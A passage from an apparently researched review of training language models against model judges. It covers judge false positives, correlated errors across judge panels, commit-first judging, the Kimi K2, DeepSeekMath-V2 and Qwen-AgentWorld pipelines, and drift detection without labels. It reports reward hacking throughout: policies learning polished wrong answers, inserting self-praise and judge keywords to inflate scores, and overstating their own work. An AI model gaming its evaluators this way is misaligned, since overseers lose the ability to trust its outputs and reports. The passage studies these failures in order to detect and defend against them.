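Wang also shows why accuracy measured on the training samples can mislead. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's sampled accuracy rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its single most likely answer rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came from sharpening, in which the policy gives the answers it already favored more often.

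These results qualify Zhou's on two points. A larger judge from the same family was harder to fool when the policy stayed the same size, although the OLMo row shows that size alone did not determine the result. Errors also transferred less: mistakes that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge fooled a Llama judge only slightly more often than ordinary mistakes did, and those that had fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred only partly. Wang's paper is another single-author preprint, with two to four runs for each pairing of policy and judge.

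### Why a panel of judges does not rescue the reward

Zhou tested the trained policy's answers on a panel of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three approved. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. In the run with the 55% result, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points. If the judges made unrelated mistakes, such a panel would reject most wrong answers.

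Overlap between the judges' errors explains only part of this failure. If the three had erred independently at the same rates, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge accepted most of them. More troubling, all three rates rose even though the policy had trained only against the Qwen judge. After the first round, all three judges accepted 255 answers to questions where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. For 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the earlier answer.

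Using the panel as the reward did not help. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Using several evaluators had similarly failed to prevent collapse in RLME.

Zhou explains these results with a short proof. Zhou assumes that every judge responds only to an answer's plausibility s. Judge i accepts with probability q_i(s), which never falls as s rises, and for a given s the judges decide independently. The panel may use any monotone voting rule, such as majority or unanimity. Monotone means that switching one vote from "reject" to "accept" can never make the panel reject an answer it would have accepted.

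1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each judge, and let the judge accept if its number is at most q_i(s).
2. Keep these numbers fixed and raise s. Each q_i(s) stays the same or increases, so votes can change only from "reject" to "accept".
3. Under a monotone rule, the panel's decision can then change only towards acceptance.
4. The panel always accepts when every judge does, so its probability of accepting, h(s), satisfies

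$$h(s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If every judge becomes nearly certain to accept as s grows, so does the panel. For example, if three judges each accept a clumsy wrong answer with probability 0.3 and a polished wrong answer with probability 0.95, a majority vote accepts 22% of the clumsy answers and 99% of the polished ones. Requiring unanimity lowers these figures to 3% and 86%, but the policy still gains by adding polish.

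The proof assumes that the judges respond only to plausibility, so it doesn't cover a judge that actually adds up the numbers. The conclusion also requires wrong answers that every judge is almost sure to accept, and such answers may be hard to find. In Wang's experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still rejected about half of the wrong answers late in training. A panel that included a judge like this and required unanimous acceptance would still reject some wrong answers.

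Judges' errors overlap even when nobody trains against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the panel is worth about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the reported figure. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation a very large panel would still be worth fewer than five independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones.

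Judges can also wrongly reject the same correct answers. These shared errors lower the judge-truth gap, so the gap tends to hide them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5. Strict judges rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about such capitals. After training on these votes, the models abstained on 85–95% of the former-state capital questions they could previously answer.

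In the same experiments, mistaken acceptances hardly spread to new questions. A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. This seems to conflict with Zhou's audit, in which the inflation appeared on questions outside the training set. The likely reason is that a worked solution has a style that can carry over to another question, while a short factual answer has few features that can. Yue and Vance did find that rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight of their runs.

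### A judge that answers first

Zhou tried telling the judge to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain. With the candidate solution in front of it, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The remedy that worked, commit-first judging, changed both the order of the steps and the rule for acceptance:

1. The judge writes its own answer in a fixed format before it makes any comparison, even if the candidate is already visible.
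2. It then compares this answer with the candidate's final answer.
3. It accepts the candidate only if the two match.

The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, only one or two mistakes in an audit of 128 questions, and the judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. A stricter version, blind solving, hides the candidate answer from the judge entirely. Zhou tested it on all 1,319 questions, and it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones after the first round and again after the second.

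A simple bound explains the improvement. If the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate, it can match a wrong candidate only when the judge is wrong too. Therefore

$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

An accuracy of 93% limits f to at most 7%. The recomputing judge's rate is 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so the candidate must have influenced its verdicts. Strictly, this bound should use accuracy on the questions that the policy gets wrong, which are probably harder than average.

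Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three seeds and two rounds. With the ordinary judge's reward, the false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89% on the same questions. Accuracy still hardly changed, which is less surprising because rewarding the true answers had added only 3 points.

Committing to an answer first may not explain all of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the blind solver could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Zhou says the judges in the 128-question audit differed only in whether they committed first. That makes the audit better evidence that the order of the steps matters, though it was small.

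More reasoning does not fully prevent policies from exploiting a judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that judges that did not reason were easy to exploit, while policies trained against reasoning judges also scored well with a stronger "gold-standard" judge. But those policies had learned to write adversarial responses that deceived other judges too.

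### When answering first fails

Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In Zhou's programming experiment, it reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same problem with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and the search repeatedly kept the two highest-scoring programs as seeds for the next batch. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

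| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Commit-first judge, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging touching intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the faulty programs merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. On the second task, the judge's own program accepted malformed text, and in one run the candidates' final score on the hidden tests exactly matched that program's score. The success on the first task may have been partly luck, since the judge solved it only once in three separate attempts.

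Gozel recommends having the judge solve the tasks and checking its answers before relying on it. This takes few resources but requires trusted tests. The study covered only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The study also examined the default settings of eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant configurations required the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the candidate, and nine prompted it to work through the problem with the candidate already visible, the method that had failed for Zhou.

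A capable judge can still share the policy's mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 7% of questions and the policy always gives the same wrong answer on those. If the policy is wrong on 80% of all questions, the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers the judge accepts) is 7/80, or about 9%. If the policy improves until it is wrong on only 20%, the rate rises to 35%, because the shared errors make up more of those that remain. The gap between judged and true accuracy never exceeds 7 points, but training cannot correct the shared errors and will reinforce them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so the overlap may well grow as models improve.

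When the judge and the policy are the same model, blind solving is close to a majority-vote reward, since the policy is rewarded for agreeing with another of its own answers. Zhou's solver had an advantage because it could reason at length and the policy could not. Without that advantage, and with the solver trained alongside the policy, the two could converge on the same wrong answers, as happened in majority-vote training. Two rounds are too few to rule this out.

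The method also needs an answer that a program can match. A judge could write its own essay before grading another, but a good essay need not resemble the judge's. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) similarly reports that reference answers helped judges when only one answer was acceptable but harmed their judgements when many were. When judges graded summaries, a reference led them to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of executable tests before reading the response, but has not tried this. A judge that misunderstands the task would probably repeat the misunderstanding in its rubric or tests.

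## Model judges in large training runs: Kimi K2, DeepSeekMath-V2 and Qwen-AgentWorld

Commercial developers already train models against judges that work from rubrics, on a much larger scale than the experiments described so far. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a general assistant with a trillion parameters. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The Qwen team at Alibaba built a world model, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), that predicts how a computer environment would respond to an agent's action. Given a terminal command, for instance, the model predicts the text that the terminal would print.

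None of the three teams relied on model judgement alone.

| | Who labels | Does the judge change? | Trusted signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | The model ranks its own responses | Yes, throughout reinforcement learning | Reference answers and program tests, on tasks that have them |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A trained verifier scores proofs | Between rounds, but not while the proof writer trains | Experts' scores, with no new ones in the last two rounds |
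| Qwen-AgentWorld | A model judge rates predictions | The team describes no updates | Executable checks on part of the data |

### How checkable tasks train Kimi K2's critic

Kimi K2's reinforcement learning mixes two kinds of task. In mathematics, logic and programming, the trainer can usually compare an answer with a reference or run tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judges itself:

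1. The model, acting as the "actor", writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The model, acting as the "critic", compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. The ranking supplies the reward.

Three core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone. Other rubrics forbid specific tricks, and Moonshot's data team wrote more for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh any rubric that Moonshot hasn't made mandatory "against its internal priors", so the model's existing preferences still influence the ranking.

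The critic first learns to judge from public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating it with the actor's latest responses to tasks whose results can be checked. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this uses verifiable rewards to better estimate non-verifiable ones.

A good argument for this design is that mathematics can help correct some of the critic's biases. If the actor learns that a confident tone wins comparisons, it will probably use the same tone in mathematics, where checking against reference answers shows that many confident responses are wrong. The critic can then learn to give tone less weight, and this may carry over to how it judges essays. The correction does not reach errors that occur only in open-ended work, such as overrating sentimental endings in short stories.

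Moonshot gives no evidence that the critic's judgement transfers in this way. It could test this by training a second model with a frozen critic and having people compare the two models' open-ended responses, or by measuring the critic's agreement with people at several points in training. Moonshot reports neither test, and it does not state whether the actor and critic keep sharing weights.

The training loss does little to limit drift over many rounds. For each sampled response, the trainer minimises

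$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{old}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

Here r̄ is the average reward for the prompt, π_old is the previous policy, and τ has the same role as β in the KL penalty. The loss is zero when the response's log-probability has changed by (r − r̄)/τ. With τ = 1, a reward difference of 0.5 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Because π_old is updated each round, the odds are multiplied by e^5, or about 148, if the critic keeps the same preference for ten rounds.

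Two other limits do not depend on the critic. Training penalizes responses that exceed the token budget for their type of task, so the policy cannot keep gaining reward by writing longer responses. An additional loss on hand-selected examples helps the policy retain what it learned from them.

### When a verifier takes over from the experts

DeepSeek's task was harder to check because proofs often have no final answer for a program to match, and even a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Shao and colleagues therefore needed a judge that could assess proofs without a reference solution.

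DeepSeekMath-V2 used 17,503 competition problems, for which a model wrote candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A verifier model learned to list a proof's problems and then predict the mathematicians' score. If its output followed the required format, its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's prediction.

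Under this reward, the verifier can earn full marks on a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. To prevent this, the researchers had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, then used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

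The meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's predicted scores. But these grades are a proxy reward that the verifier was trained to raise, so only fresh expert grades could confirm that it was inventing fewer flaws.

The verifier then stays fixed while another copy of the model, the generator, learns to write proofs that it scores highly. Afterwards, the researchers retrain the verifier on the generator's new proofs and begin another round. While experts label those proofs, this resembles the procedure that Wolf and colleagues tested, in which an outside labeller corrected each new reward model. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

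1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks it several times and a majority vote decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a label of 1.

The procedure leaves out any remaining proofs unless an expert labels them.

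These labels can be better than the verifier's ordinary verdicts, because the procedure uses far more computation and confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. If the verifier finds a given flaw in 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts finds it is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%. He et al. report preliminary evidence that performance keeps improving with self-verification rewards, which rely on the same asymmetry between finding and confirming, but rises and then falls with voting and confidence rewards.

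The benefit depends on the verifier having a reasonable chance of detecting the flaw. If it detects the flaw in 1% of attempts, 64 attempts will all miss it 53% of the time. A flaw that it never detects gets a label of 1 regardless of the number of attempts, and the next verifier learns to accept it. The generator starts from the verifier's weights, so it probably misses some of the same flaws.

Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments" but give no figures, so readers cannot tell how often a flawed proof received a label of 1, or whether this became more common from the first automatic round to the second.

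### Policies that praise their own work

All three teams took steps to keep their models from overstating the quality of their own work. The clearest case of overstatement is in Qwen-AgentWorld, whose judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and overall quality. The policy learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

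The Qwen team used three countermeasures:

- **Executable checks.** For part of the data, a program marks the prediction right or wrong.
- **Exact matching.** The judge's instructions separate content that has only one correct form, such as the text of a file, from details such as timestamps that nobody could predict. The first kind must match exactly, so praise inserted there earns nothing.
- **Hidden reasoning.** The trainer passes only the predicted output to the judge, which never sees the policy's reasoning.

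The executable checks alone may be a weak deterrent. The judge's ratings produce a score from 5 to 25, the program awards 0 or 25, and the team combines the two in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that ratio applies within each reward, raising the average rating by one point adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while failing the check subtracts only 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. Praise would then increase the reward whenever it raised the average rating by more than about 0.56 points, even if it made the prediction fail the check. RLME's logarithmic reward penalised exposed mistakes far more severely.

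Hiding the reasoning from the judge prevents the policy from using it to persuade the judge, for example by claiming to have checked every detail. It also removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that impresses the judge, so the reasoning may stay more useful to people investigating the model. But the judge still has to read the output, and the policy put its praise there. Training also still shapes the hidden reasoning, because when a line of thought leads to an output that fools the judge, the update makes both more likely.

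The team also tried a reward more closely tied to real data, but it did not solve the problem. They showed the judge the environment's real output and asked whether the policy's prediction or the initial model's was closer to it. Training was slow because this reward had only two values and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible. Developers may accept a more exploitable reward because it gives the policy more detailed feedback.

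Moonshot tried to prevent self-praise with rubrics that prohibit Kimi K2 from opening a response with compliments, such as telling the user they asked a good question, and from explaining why its response is good. On instruction-following tasks, Moonshot separately checks for false claims that the model has followed the instructions.

These rules may have strengthened another bias, a preference for confident responses even when the question is uncertain. Moonshot acknowledges that the ban on self-assessment covers phrases such as "I might be wrong", and that the core rubrics favour a single clear answer. Lamparth and colleagues measured a similar substitution when a length penalty made their policy more confident and less accurate. Moonshot does not measure the effect in Kimi K2. The model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is based on the number of correct answers, so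 it does not show whether the wrong ones had become more assertive.

DeepSeek instead rewarded accurate self-criticism. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it with the reward

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\left(1-|s'-s|\right)m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the meta-verification grade for its self-analysis. The reward is zero if the response breaks the required format. With m = 1, the rewards are:

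| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator gives itself 1 | Generator gives itself the verifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Unlike in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, a high self-grade helps only if the verifier also scores the proof highly. The formula also rewards accurate grades, which their Honest condition did not.

That external score still comes from a model. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a 1, the generator earns full reward for also scoring it 1. It would lose 0.24 if it reported the flaw and scored the proof 0. The reward therefore trains the generator to predict the verifier's score, which matches an honest self-assessment only when the verifier is right.

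### What the published results can show

DeepSeek provides the strongest evidence that a judge remained useful to the end of training. For the hardest competitions, the final model started with 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then refined the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. This search strongly favours proofs that the model's own verification overrates. Even so, experts who graded the highest-scoring proofs accepted complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, the model solved four of the six problems and earned partial credit on a fifth.

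Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. They do not report how many wrong proofs also passed all 64, so the results do not give the false-positive rate, which is needed to judge how far to trust the verification. They say only that, on problems it did not fully solve, the generator "typically" identified the genuine flaws.

Some of DeepSeek's other comparisons rely on its own verifier. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as graded by DeepSeek's final verifier. This grading favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because its training rewarded proofs that earlier versions of the verifier scored highly.

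The best outside evidence on Kimi K2 comes from LMSYS Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' responses. In July 2025, more than 3,000 votes placed K2 fifth overall and first among open models. These votes reflect how much people liked the finished assistant, but they do not show how much the self-critique reward contributed or whether the critic became less accurate during training. K2's 85% win rate in creative writing on another test, Arena-Hard, is weaker evidence because a model judged the responses.

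The Qwen team came closest to measuring drift as training progressed. In one experiment, they applied reinforcement learning only to terminal tasks and tested the model on four text domains every ten steps. Within 100 steps, the terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 and the software engineering score from 52.0 to 63.5, and the gains remained stable. The judge, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the environment's real output, so empty praise was less likely to raise the score.

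This is an incomplete check for drift because the tests scored the same five qualities that training rewarded, and the team does not compare the test scores with the training reward at each step. It is also unclear whether the training judge saw the real outputs. The description of self-praise gives examples but no rates, so readers cannot tell how well each countermeasure worked.

Using the world model to train another model provides more independent evidence. The Qwen team trained an agent in environments that Qwen-AgentWorld simulated and tested it on two benchmarks of everyday computer tasks. Its scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, they reached only 66.7 and 47.8. A simulator that had mainly learned to get higher scores from its judge without simulating more accurately would be unlikely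 to help this much. But Qwen-AgentWorld had also learned from more than ten million recorded interactions, so we can't attribute all of the gains to the judge's reward.

One training failure came from how the team chose examples, not from self-praise. When the team took several examples from the same recorded interaction, they shared a long opening and training soon collapsed. Using only one example from each interaction solved the problem. A collapse under a model judge therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has fooled the judge.

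### When a rubric keeps its wording but changes its meaning

Other developers also use rubrics in training. According to Shan and Shao, the DeepSeek-V4 technical report describes rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers set criteria such as creativity and coherence for chat and role-playing data. Shan and Shao note that developers often document these practices only partly.

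They also argue that a criterion can change its meaning during training while its text stays the same, which they call semantic drift. They identify three causes:

- **Distribution shift:** The policy's responses change. "Factual accuracy" means something different when most responses are correct than when most are wrong.
- **Criterion gaming:** The policy satisfies the wording but not the intention, for example by writing "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it.
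- **An evolving evaluator:** The judge's weights change, so it applies the same words differently.

The first two can occur with a frozen judge and give the policy room to exploit it. The third is label drift. Kimi K2 is exposed to all three because its actor and critic both change during training.

To measure semantic drift, Shan and Shao propose scoring a fixed set of responses at the start and again at each later round t:

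$$\text{Drift}(c,t) = 1 - \text{corr}(s_t, s_0)$$

Here c is a criterion, and s_0 and s_t are the responses' scores on it at the start and in round t. Suppose a judge first scores five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and later scores them 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8, so the drift is 0.2.

This measure quantifies the earlier idea of re-grading stored responses and has the same limits. It captures only the third cause, and it cannot show whether the judge is improving, since the later order in the example could be the correct one. It also misses uniform inflation, because adding a point to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

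Shan and Shao suggest comparing the scores with those of a strong, fixed judge or with human annotations. If the correlation falls too far, developers would rewrite the rubric or ask people to audit it. The threshold would depend on the correlation at the start of training.

They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure, and describe semantic drift as their own synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. They say direct evidence comes from a system named EvoLM, whose rubrics changed from "Ensure mathematical accuracy" to criteria such as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". But the wording itself changed, so the example shows a rubric becoming more specific, not the same words taking on a new meaning.

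Kimi K2's critic would provide a better test if Moonshot has kept copies of it from different stages of training. Each copy could grade the same stored responses using the same rubrics, and people could grade some of those responses too.

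## Can the drift be detected without human labels?

Researchers usually found the drift described so far by comparing responses with correct answers that training had not used. Developers often train on a model's judgements because such answers are scarce, so they would like to detect drift using only the policy's responses and the judge's verdicts.

Statistics computed only from the policy's responses, the judge's verdicts and their probabilities cannot always show whether training has made the policy more accurate. Suppose a question asks for the year of an obscure treaty. Before training, the policy answers 1848 in 60% of its responses and 1849 in the rest. After training, it answers 1848 in 90% of them, and the judge accepts 1848 every time. If the treaty dates from 1848, accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%. If it dates from 1849, accuracy has fallen from 40% to 10%. The responses, verdicts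 and probabilities are the same in both cases, so a detector that relies on them will either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the drift in the second.

Every label-free detector therefore relies on an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar result for an agent whose observed rewards may be corrupt. If the corruption can take any form, no strategy does well in every possible environment. In the paper's example, a robot observes a high reward while standing in the shower. That reward may be corrupt, but if the robot bakes cakes instead, the reward for baking may be the corrupt one. According to the paper, researchers need to specify how the observed reward relates to the true one.

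In mathematics, a detector can sometimes reject a wrong answer without a human label by working out the correct one. For example, a detector that can multiply can reject 398 as the answer to 17 × 24. But it then relies on its own calculation as well as the model's responses and verdicts, and it is only as reliable as that calculation.

Some conclusions about a judge's mistakes hold whatever the correct labels are. If a question has one correct answer, a judge that accepts k different answers to it has made at least k − 1 mistakes. A trainer that samples several responses per question can count these contradictions to get a lower limit on the number of false acceptances. Disagreement between two judges gives a similar limit, as it did for the two internal rewards that Zhou and colleagues compared.

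These limits can only show that a judge is unreliable, because a judge that accepts the same wrong answer every time never contradicts itself. The test also becomes less useful if the model is trained to pass it. Zhou and colleagues penalise disagreement between the two rewards, so later agreement may only reflect the penalty.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

With three judges, agreement can reveal accuracy if their errors are independent. Suppose judge i is right with probability a_i, whether the answer it marks is correct or not. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

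$$A_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Writing b_i for 2a_i − 1 turns this into 2A_ij − 1 = b_i b_j. Three judges give three such equations, and solving them for the first judge gives

$$b_1^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8 and the first judge is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third. If the first judge accepts 58% of the policy's answers, the policy must be right 60% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

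However, b₁ could also be −0.8. Judges that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with one another as often as judges that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. This is the two-worlds problem again, with correct and incorrect answers swapped. Assuming that the judges are right more often than wrong removes the ambiguity, but training can make that assumption false. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the trained policy's judge accepted 94% of answers when only 20% were correct, so its verdicts were right at most 26% of the time.

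Shared errors cause a worse problem. Suppose all three judges are wrong together on some fraction of the answers and make independent errors on the rest, with the accuracies given above. The same formula then produces these estimates:

| Answers on which all three judges are wrong | True accuracies | Accuracies estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| 20% | 72%, 64%, 56% | 91%, 85%, 78% |
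| 40% | 54%, 48%, 42% | 93%, 90%, 84% |

The estimates rise as the judges get worse, because shared mistakes count as agreement. A policy that learns to make mistakes that all three judges miss would produce this pattern.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share many errors even before anyone trains against them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

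*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across the questions. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, since they would be more common among questions that every model fails.

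Choosing judges from different developers does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More capable judges may not help either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

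These studies mostly concern models answering questions, which is a different task from judging answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* includes a more relevant test, in which models judge programs. Before any training against them, three judges from two model families all accepted the same 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

Comparing models can still help detect errors when those errors are only partly independent. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, trained several policies on different subsets of the questions and computed rewards from their pooled answers. Disagreement between the policies helped identify answers that one policy gave confidently but wrongly. The method improved results by 6.2% over the best self-rewarding alternative and came within 3.6% of training on correct answers.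 It works only for mistakes that at least some of the policies avoid.

### Warning signs during training

Another assumption is that drift leaves recognisable traces, such as a jump in KL divergence or a change in response length. These signs can reveal some failures, but they can all miss a wrong answer that looks normal.

| Warning sign | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in KL divergence | The policy abandons its usual responses | Small changes that fool the judge |
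| Falling entropy | Responses become nearly identical | Collapse into random words before a fixed answer |
| Change in length | Padding, repetition or very short answers | Mistakes of ordinary length |
| One final answer across many prompts | A shortcut that ignores the question | A different wrong answer to each question |
| Reward close to its maximum | Unanimous votes or a judge that accepts everything | Whether the accepted answers are right |

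There is no obvious KL divergence at which training goes wrong. In experiments by He and colleagues, majority-vote training on 32 problems stayed stable and reached a divergence of 0.057 after 600 steps, while training on 512 problems collapsed at only about twice that divergence. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with retrained reward models, the true score became negative at a divergence of about 200. The two teams may have averaged over tokens differently, which is another reason not to reuse one project's threshold in another.

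Entropy is also hard to interpret, because it fell quickly in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs but rose late in the run by Wilson and colleagues. When He and colleagues compared base models with fine-tuned versions from the same families, the base models started with higher entropy but collapsed sooner, by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

In the Gemma experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, response length would have distinguished the three runs with inflated acceptance from the two without it. At least 40% of responses hit the length limit in each of the three, compared with 12% and 23% in the other two. But a developer watching only for longer responses would have missed the Qwen policy's accepted mistakes, which became shorter.

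The most specific sign of majority-vote collapse is the same final answer winning on many different questions, which is easy to count. The trainer needs to compare that count with the number expected without collapse, since about half the answers on a yes-or-no test may match anyway. Counting would not reveal a shortcut such as copying the last number in each question, because the resulting answers would differ.

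Rising agreement is a poor warning sign because it also occurs in healthy training. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the majority-vote reward rose almost as fast when they trained the model on correct answers as when they trained it on votes. An experiment by He and colleagues matches the two-worlds argument even more closely. Their model reached near-unanimity on 32 randomly chosen problems while its accuracy on them stayed high. It also moved towards unanimity on 32 problems selected for wrong majority answers, where every vote was eventually wrong.

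Confident, well-presented mistakes are the hardest to detect. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that no fixed score threshold tested separated the Qwen policy's accepted mistakes from its correct answers.

### Which published diagnostics need true answers

Several diagnostics designed for training without labels use correct answers somewhere in the calculation.

| Diagnostic | Does it need true answers? |
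|---|---|
| Model Collapse Step | Yes, although its published description says otherwise |
| Reward noise and symmetry bias | Yes |
| Self-feedback bias | No, but interpreting it does |
| Judge-truth gap and false-positive rate | Yes |
| Coherence of label errors | Yes |
| Disagreement between internal rewards | No |
| Ordinary acceptance minus blind-solve acceptance | No, but the judge must be able to solve the task |

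He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the point at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1%, and they list it as not requiring the correct answers. But their formula for reward accuracy compares the reward each response gets from the majority vote with the reward it would get from the correct answer. When all eight responses to a problem give the same answer, reward accuracy on that problem is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the responses alone don't show which.

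The measure still saves computation. Testing seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs on correct answers. It should also save some labels, since the longest test ran for 195 steps of 32 problems and so needed answers to at most 6,240 problems. A labelled subset would probably be enough to detect such a large fall.

Tan and colleagues propose three measures of how self-rewarding goes wrong. One of them, reward noise, is the average absolute difference between the reward each response received and the reward it would have received if graded against the correct answer. Suppose six of ten responses give 398, three give 408 and one gives 448, so majority voting rewards the six. Reward noise is 0 if 398 is correct, but 0.9 if 408 is correct, because the six rewarded responses are wrong and the three correct ones went unrewarded. The responses and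 rewards available to the trainer are the same in both cases.

Symmetry bias indicates whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or towards denying reward to right ones, so it needs correct answers too. Self-feedback bias does not. It is

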